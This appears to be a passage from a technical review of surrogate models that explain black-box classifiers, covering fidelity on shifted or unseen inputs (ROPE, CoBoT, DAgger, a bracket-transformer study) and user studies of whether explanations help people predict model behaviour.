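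The test has the same weakness in both cases. Someone chooses a simpler model because it agrees with the original on a sample, but the sample may not cover all of the original's behaviour. An ordinary surrogate seems to have less protection, because it keeps none of the original's internal mechanisms.

A readable model can generalise better than the network it was extracted from, so its accuracy on new inputs can overstate how well the network generalises. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), researchers extracted the form of a formula from a network that predicts a property of dark-matter halos. They then fitted the formula's constants to the network's training data, which left out the 20% of halos with the highest values. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the halos left out, while the formula's rose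 from 0.081 to 0.089.

The formula is an improvement on the network for scientists who want to predict halos, but as a description of the network, it doesn't show that the network's error more than doubles. The network's error can't exceed the formula's error plus the difference between their predictions, so on the new halos the predictions must differ by at least 0.142 − 0.089 = 0.053 on average. Gajcin and colleagues' rules for a harm classifier had the same defect, because they stayed accurate on padded texts that caused the classifier to make errors.

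### Models that differ only on new inputs

A later study with brackets comes closer to the situation of someone who sees only a model's outputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of a single bracket type. Every training sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could learn to check either the counts or the nesting.

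| Sequence | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with an opening bracket | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes | this kind |
| (())) | no | no | yes | this kind |
|)( | yes | no | yes | no |
| ))(( | yes | no | no | no |

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sequence. On sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, some networks accepted nearly everything and others rejected nearly everything. A surrogate that only counts brackets would therefore have about 99% fidelity to every network on familiar sequences, but close to 0% fidelity on the new ones to a network that had learned to check nesting.

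A few single-layer networks accepted any new sequence that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar sequences, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, even a perfect account of how such a network classifies familiar inputs would not describe how it classifies new ones.

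Li and colleagues could partly predict the behaviour from the networks' internals. Some attention heads singled out positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Networks whose heads did this on familiar sequences were more likely to check nesting on new ones. But the heads did not always cause the behaviour. When the researchers forced the networks to spread their attention evenly, those with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested sequences, while those with another type became better.

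This method needs access to the internals and a large collection of similar networks, which the bank's regulator won't have. But anyone who can query a model can separate the two rules with a sequence such as `)(`. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study trained models, recommends tests that keep the proposed mechanism intact while breaking the shortcuts that compete with it. The hard part of designing such a test is thinking of the right shortcut to break. In the bank's case, the test would be to query the model about high earners in cheap postcodes.

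### When the surrogate changes its own inputs

A surrogate for a controller, such as the program that balances a pole on a cart, can create new inputs when it runs in place of the controller. A slightly wrong push can tilt the pole into a position that the controller would never have reached. The surrogate has no training data there, so its next push may be worse.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") addresses this by running the surrogate and recording the situations it reaches, along with the action the original controller would take in each. The builder adds these examples to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit decision trees to situations from runs of both the original controller and the tree. *ORCAID* (2026), which builds rules for controllers with continuous actions, adds only the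 situations in which the rules and the controller differ significantly.

This works because the original model can label any situation. Accumulating errors matter even if nobody runs the surrogate, because a reader who uses its rules to predict the controller's next ten steps will make the same errors. The bank's surrogate doesn't affect who applies, so its builder has to guess how the inputs will change.

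### Fitting a surrogate to many possible shifts

If the builder doesn't know how the inputs will change, one option is to prepare for the worst of many possible changes. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, introduced a method called ROPE that looks for the surrogate

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\text{loss}\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

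Here *p* is the distribution of the original inputs, and δ is a shift that adds a fixed amount to each feature, such as 5 percentage points to everyone's debt. The set Δ contains the allowed shifts. It limits both the change in any one feature and the total change across all features, which favours shifts that mainly affect a few features.

This helps in the earlier example, where a surrogate that uses income perfectly matches a model that uses property prices. Suppose property prices can shift by up to 0.1 standard deviations while income stays the same. A rise of 0.1 changes the model's decision for the 4% of applicants just below the threshold, so the income surrogate's fidelity falls to 96%. A surrogate that uses property prices, as the model does, stays at 100% and therefore scores higher on the objective.

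The worst shift for the whole population is hard to compute, so ROPE considers the worst shift for each applicant separately. In the example, the score becomes 92%, because applicants just above the threshold now also count as errors, since a fall in property prices would change their decisions. This stricter score never underestimates the error. It also supports a guarantee for numerical outputs. If the average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing one feature by an allowed amount changes the surrogate's output and the black box's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

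For linear surrogates, the program finds the shift that increases the error most for each input and adjusts the coefficients to reduce that error. For rules, it samples shifts and counts a rule as wrong about a record if the black box gives a different label after any of them. However, it checks the rule's conditions only on the unshifted record, so it can count a correct rule as wrong about records near the rule's boundary. Suppose the black box predicts high risk exactly when debt exceeds 40%. The rule "if debt exceeds 40%, predict high risk" matches it exactly, but the program counts the rule as wrong about someone with a debt of 42% if a sampled shift lowers the debt to 39%, where the rule no longer applies.

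#### Results in other states, schools and counties

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on 31,000 defendants from two states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two counties. They fitted each explanation to data from one place and measured its fidelity in both. The table gives results for a five-layer neural network.

| Method | Bail: same state → other | Students: same district → other | Patients: same county → other |
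|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, combined into a global summary | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP, combined into a global summary | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, one decision set per cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE lost the most fidelity, between 15 and 18 points, and ended up little better than chance on the student data. ROPE with one decision set lost only 2 to 4 points, but partly because it started lower. On the bail data, its fidelity was 11 points below MUSE's in the original state and only 2 points above it in the other. The trade-off was much better on the student data, where ROPE was 1 point below MUSE on the original inputs and 12 points above it on the new ones.

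The version with one decision set per cluster did best everywhere. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that robustness does not reduce fidelity on the original data. However, they did not test clustered decision sets fitted in the ordinary way, so some of the advantage may come from having a separate rule set for each cluster.

Another experiment tested faithfulness more directly. The researchers used a readable decision set as the black box for the bail data, fitted explanations to records from the other state and counted how many of the original rules reappeared in the explanations. ROPE's single decision set recovered about 6.2 rules and MUSE 4.4, which suggests that preparing for shifts helps identify what the model actually uses.

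ROPE protects only against the shifts in Δ and perhaps some similar ones. In the example of the score that rises and then falls, allowing incomes to shift by 5,000 would extend the fitted range from 60,000 to 65,000, but the surrogate could still be badly wrong at 100,000. Allowing larger shifts would cover more of the fall, but a short surrogate would then have to describe more of the model's behaviour, including for applicants the bank may never see.

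### Surrogates that revise themselves

Another approach is to expect the surrogate to fail sometimes and repair it when it does. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a permanent record of a model's observed outputs, along with a surrogate that must agree with all of them. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, the view in the philosophy of science that a theory must fit everything observed but need not describe any hidden reality.

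Their program, CoBoT, builds the surrogate from boxes. A box might cover applicants with a debt between 40% and 60% and less than two years in the job, and predict default for them. For each new input, CoBoT obtains the black box's prediction and uses LIME to find up to three features that contributed most to it. It then looks only at boxes defined on exactly those features. If one of them contains the input and has the right class, nothing changes. Otherwise CoBoT makes one of three repairs:

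- *New features.* If CoBoT has no boxes for this combination of features, it creates one that contains only the new input.
- *An uncovered input.* If boxes exist for these features but none contains the input, CoBoT tries to stretch one with the right class. An applicant with a debt of 65% whom the model expects to default would extend the box above from 60% to 65%. If that would make it overlap with another box, the applicant gets a separate box.
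- *A contradiction.* If the model predicts repayment for someone inside the "default" box, CoBoT dissolves the box and gives each recorded applicant in it a separate one. It then merges the closest boxes of the same class, as long as the result doesn't overlap with any other.

If two inputs have the same values for the selected features but different predictions, no box can separate them, so CoBoT allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds the surrogate from the stored record.

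The boxes never extend beyond the observed values. In the income example, a box that ends at 60,000 makes no prediction at 80,000, whereas the straight line makes a wrong one. Inside a box, the model may still behave differently between the recorded points, and Müller and colleagues offer no guarantee for new inputs.

One test of CoBoT used a neural network that predicts the age group of abalone, a type of shellfish, from seven measurements. After 4,177 observations, the surrogate had 20 boxes and agreed with the network on every observation. The method requires this agreement, so it isn't evidence about new inputs. The number of repairs is more informative, because CoBoT checks each observation before learning from it. 187 observations (4.5%) needed a repair, so the existing boxes already matched the network on the other 95.5%.

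Even this figure probably overstates how well the boxes predict the network. CoBoT chooses the features with LIME, which explains the class the network has already predicted and needs 5,000 altered copies of each input. The 20 boxes were spread over 16 combinations of features, so at least 12 combinations had only one box and therefore only one class. For those, the choice of features already reveals much of the answer. The surrogate also can't be applied to a new abalone's measurements without querying the network.

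If a surrogate can always be repaired, some repairs may be ad hoc, restoring its fit without explaining anything more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish between how well an explanation fits the data it came from and how well it does on later data. They also prefer explanations that are *hard to vary*, meaning that no small modification improves the fit by enough to justify the added complexity. A surrogate with 4,177 boxes, one for each abalone, would satisfy CoBoT's requirement of perfect agreement but explain nothing. Twenty boxes are far from that extreme, but the surrogate would become a list of past cases if the number of boxes started to grow as fast as the number of observations.

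Müller and colleagues also assume that the black box never changes. If the bank retrains its model, old records may contradict new ones, and CoBoT would treat the conflict as a fault in the surrogate. The bank would have to start a new record, although it could reuse the old applicants by running the new model on them.

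## What people learn from a surrogate

Fidelity compares two models, so people can study a surrogate with 95% fidelity and still be unable to predict what the black box will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In a *forward* test, for example, people see a new loan applicant and predict whether a bank's model will approve the loan. In a *counterfactual* test, they learn that the model refused someone and predict what it would do if that person had less debt.

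Simulatability differs from satisfaction, which is how good people think an explanation is. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that text written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about the same amount for local and global explanations, but such ratings don't show whether anyone could better predict the black-box model's outputs.

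Trust, the willingness to rely on a model, is a separate matter. According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even wrong ones. In the bail study described earlier, nearly everyone who saw the model itself rejected it, but for two of the surrogates, most readers would have deployed the model.

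### Why a control group is necessary

Suppose people who have never seen a surrogate can correctly predict the bank model's decision for 75 of 100 applicants, because they also expect heavy debts to lead to a refusal. If people who have read a surrogate get 77 right, they have learned very little from it, although 77% sounds high on its own.

Hase and Bansal therefore tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then restudied the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. The researchers chose cases on which the model was right half the time, so that guessing the true answer would score only 50%.

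Before seeing any explanation, people correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time for a film review classifier and 71% for a model that predicted incomes. Five kinds of local explanation mostly did little to improve their accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method based on similar past cases raised it by 10 points in counterfactual tests. These were the only two statistically significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

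An explanation can add less when people can already predict the model well. Hong and Roth (2026) measured this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using language models as the readers. Explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger reader's by about 15.

Explanations might also help just by making people pay more attention. To rule this out, researchers can give one group meaningless explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on image classifiers in which meaningless explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's output, so a bad explanation can be worse than none.

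### Extracted trees and MUSE

The main user studies of surrogates had no comparison group that worked without an explanation. Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning for their study of extracted trees. For the diabetes forest, each student answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five similar ones about a list of rules. One question asked which patients a quit-smoking programme should target to reduce diabetes. Answering it requires finding the group for whom smoking affects the prediction. For the cart-pole controller, the students answered three questions about a tree with 15 nodes and a decision set.

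The students were more accurate with the diabetes tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02). On cart-pole, the difference between the tree and the decision set was not significant. Students had particular trouble with the rule list when they had to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. On that question, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

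Lakkaraju and colleagues gave each of 33 people one of three summaries of a neural network that predicts depression. Each person answered five questions, such as whether they could be "absolutely sure" that the network would label a 65-year-old woman healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE summaries organised around the features in each question.

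| Summary | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 s |
| 2016 decision set | 89.2% | 231 s |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 s |
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 s |

If the first three groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over the 2016 decision set was about three answers. The differences in time are more impressive, although Lakkaraju and colleagues report no significance test for either measure. The researchers had also already picked out the relevant features for the customised version, an advantage users would not always have.

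In both studies, an answer counted as correct if it matched the surrogate, whatever the black box predicted. The scores therefore measure how well people can read the surrogate. Someone who correctly applies MUSE's rules may be "absolutely sure" that a patient will be labelled healthy, but rules that match the network on about 80% of people don't justify that certainty.

Bastani and colleagues separately worked out the black box's own answers to most of their questions, to check whether the surrogates gave the same ones. The tree gave the right answer to all four diabetes questions they checked, and the rule list to three. On cart-pole, both surrogates were right every time. This is reassuring, but the diabetes questions were about groups, such as whether the forest classes most otherwise healthy patients over 50 as high risk, and a surrogate can answer such a question correctly while being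 wrong about how the forest classes many of the patients in the group.

### GloVE and the limits of small samples

Gajcin et al. asked 18 IBM colleagues to predict whether a safety classifier would label each of ten prompts harmful. The group that read GloVE's rules about concepts matched the classifier's label 60% of the time, and the group that read GELPE's rules about words did so 58% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The GloVE group gave higher ratings on every measure of satisfaction, but the difference was significant only for perceived usefulness (p = 0.04), and one such result can easily arise by chance when a study tests several ratings.

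Gajcin and colleagues describe a "marginal" improvement in understanding, but with nine people in each group, 60% and 58% differ by about two answers out of 90. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +16 points. So GloVE's rules could be considerably better or worse for readers than GELPE's. A study of this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points.

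The study also cannot show whether either set of rules helped, because people might have scored 60% using common sense alone. The prompts came from XSTest, where GloVE's rules match Granite Guardian's decisions on 74% of prompts and Llama Guard's on 60%, so even someone who applied the rules perfectly would have made many mistakes. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

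Small samples can still reveal a large effect or a common misunderstanding. In the study of extracted trees, about 42 of the 46 students answered the question about conditional structure correctly with the tree, compared with about 30 with the rule list. This is good evidence that rule lists confuse even people trained in machine learning, at least on questions of this kind.

### Experiments with visible and hidden models

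In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula, which had perfect fidelity because it was the model itself.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed every participant the same eight facts about each apartment. Some participants had a model that used only two of these facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers selected typical apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour on those apartments came from how the model was presented.

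The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict for a new apartment. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Both results held in the second experiment, which had 750 participants and used prices closer to the American average, although the researchers had not planned the analysis that singled out the eight-feature formula.

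Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, they followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although following either would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they still said they were more confident in the visible model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted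 people from the apartment's odd features.

A loan officer who has a surrogate on screen might similarly overlook an unusual applicant. But a visible model can help an auditor who has time to look for its faults, even if it hinders someone who has to judge a single case quickly. The researchers designed the apartment with three bathrooms by reading the coefficients and noticing how much the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms.

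### A larger test of global surrogates

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested surrogates for neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers recruited participants from an online panel and excluded 300 who failed a comprehension check, leaving 340. Each participant used a small decision tree, a set of weights for a linear formula, or a mixture of the two. The researchers chose cases on which the surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, and scored participants' answers against the network's.

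With the tree on screen, people correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. When the researchers hid the tree, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both. Showing or hiding the weights made no significant difference, perhaps because people had already memorised roughly which attributes mattered. A tree is harder to remember, and in an earlier round of interviews one participant compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

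These results show the benefit of having a tree available, but not the full benefit of learning from one, because the people who worked without the tree had seen it on other trials. Everyone also received the network's correct answer after each prediction, so a group that received only those answers might have done just as well as the people working from memory. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) included a control group but tested local explanations. Only those that gave a range of values, rather than a single value, significantly improved understanding.

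People did much worse when they had to change one attribute to reverse the network's prediction. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time if they had learned the weights and 26.8% if they had learned the tree. Simulations of the participants' reasoning suggested that larger changes would have worked more often, because the surrogate's boundary differed from the network's. Similarly, the bank applicant who reduces their debt to the surrogate's cutoff of 40% would still be rejected, because the real cutoff is 37%.

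### Fidelity, length and understanding

None of these studies varied fidelity while keeping the surrogate's length and form the same, so they don't show that higher fidelity leads to better understanding. Higher fidelity should help if people can apply the more faithful surrogate as well as the less faithful one. But builders often raise fidelity by making the surrogate longer, which can make it harder to apply.

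Suppose there are two classes, the surrogate has fidelity *F*, and a reader applies it correctly to a share *a* of cases. If the reader's mistakes are independent of the surrogate's, the reader predicts the black box correctly with probability

$$aF + (1-a)(1-F)$$

The second term covers cases where the surrogate is wrong but the reader gets the right answer by misapplying it. The table uses the fidelities of the bank's trees from earlier, with invented figures for how well people apply them.

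| Leaves | Fidelity | Reader applies the tree correctly | Reader predicts the model correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 95% | 84% |
| 8 | 93% | 90% | 84% |
| 16 | 95% | 80% | 77% |

The tree with 16 leaves has the highest fidelity but produces the worst predictions. In the wine and mushroom experiment, people who always applied the trees correctly would have scored 90%. By this formula, scores of 78.7% and 74.8% mean that people applied the trees correctly about 86% and 81% of the time.

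Some evidence suggests that longer explanations are harder to apply. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested decision sets and found that nearly every kind of added complexity slowed people down. Extra lines and newly defined concepts had a larger effect than repeated terms. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes a similar experiment in which longer decision sets also lowered accuracy, measured by whether answers followed the rules. The eight-feature apartment formula was likewise harder to predict than the two-feature one, although both had perfect fidelity.

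A surrogate's form matters as well as its length. The students did better with the 31-node diabetes tree than with a much smaller rule list, probably because a reader needs to follow only one path through a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but they compared only trees of depth two and three, and formulas with three and six weights.

The type of task may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations improved understanding in some studies and only added to people's workload in others. They tended to help with predictions from data, such as the risk of reoffending, but not with texts that people could judge for themselves. If so, explaining a harm classifier with rules may be a harder test for a surrogate than explaining a bank's lending model.

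An experiment could separate the effects by giving people trees of the same size but different fidelity, adding a group with no tree, and scoring everyone's answers against the black box's outputs. To reliably detect an improvement from 75% to 80%, it would need roughly 1,100 independent answers per group, about twelve times as many as each group gave in the GloVE study.
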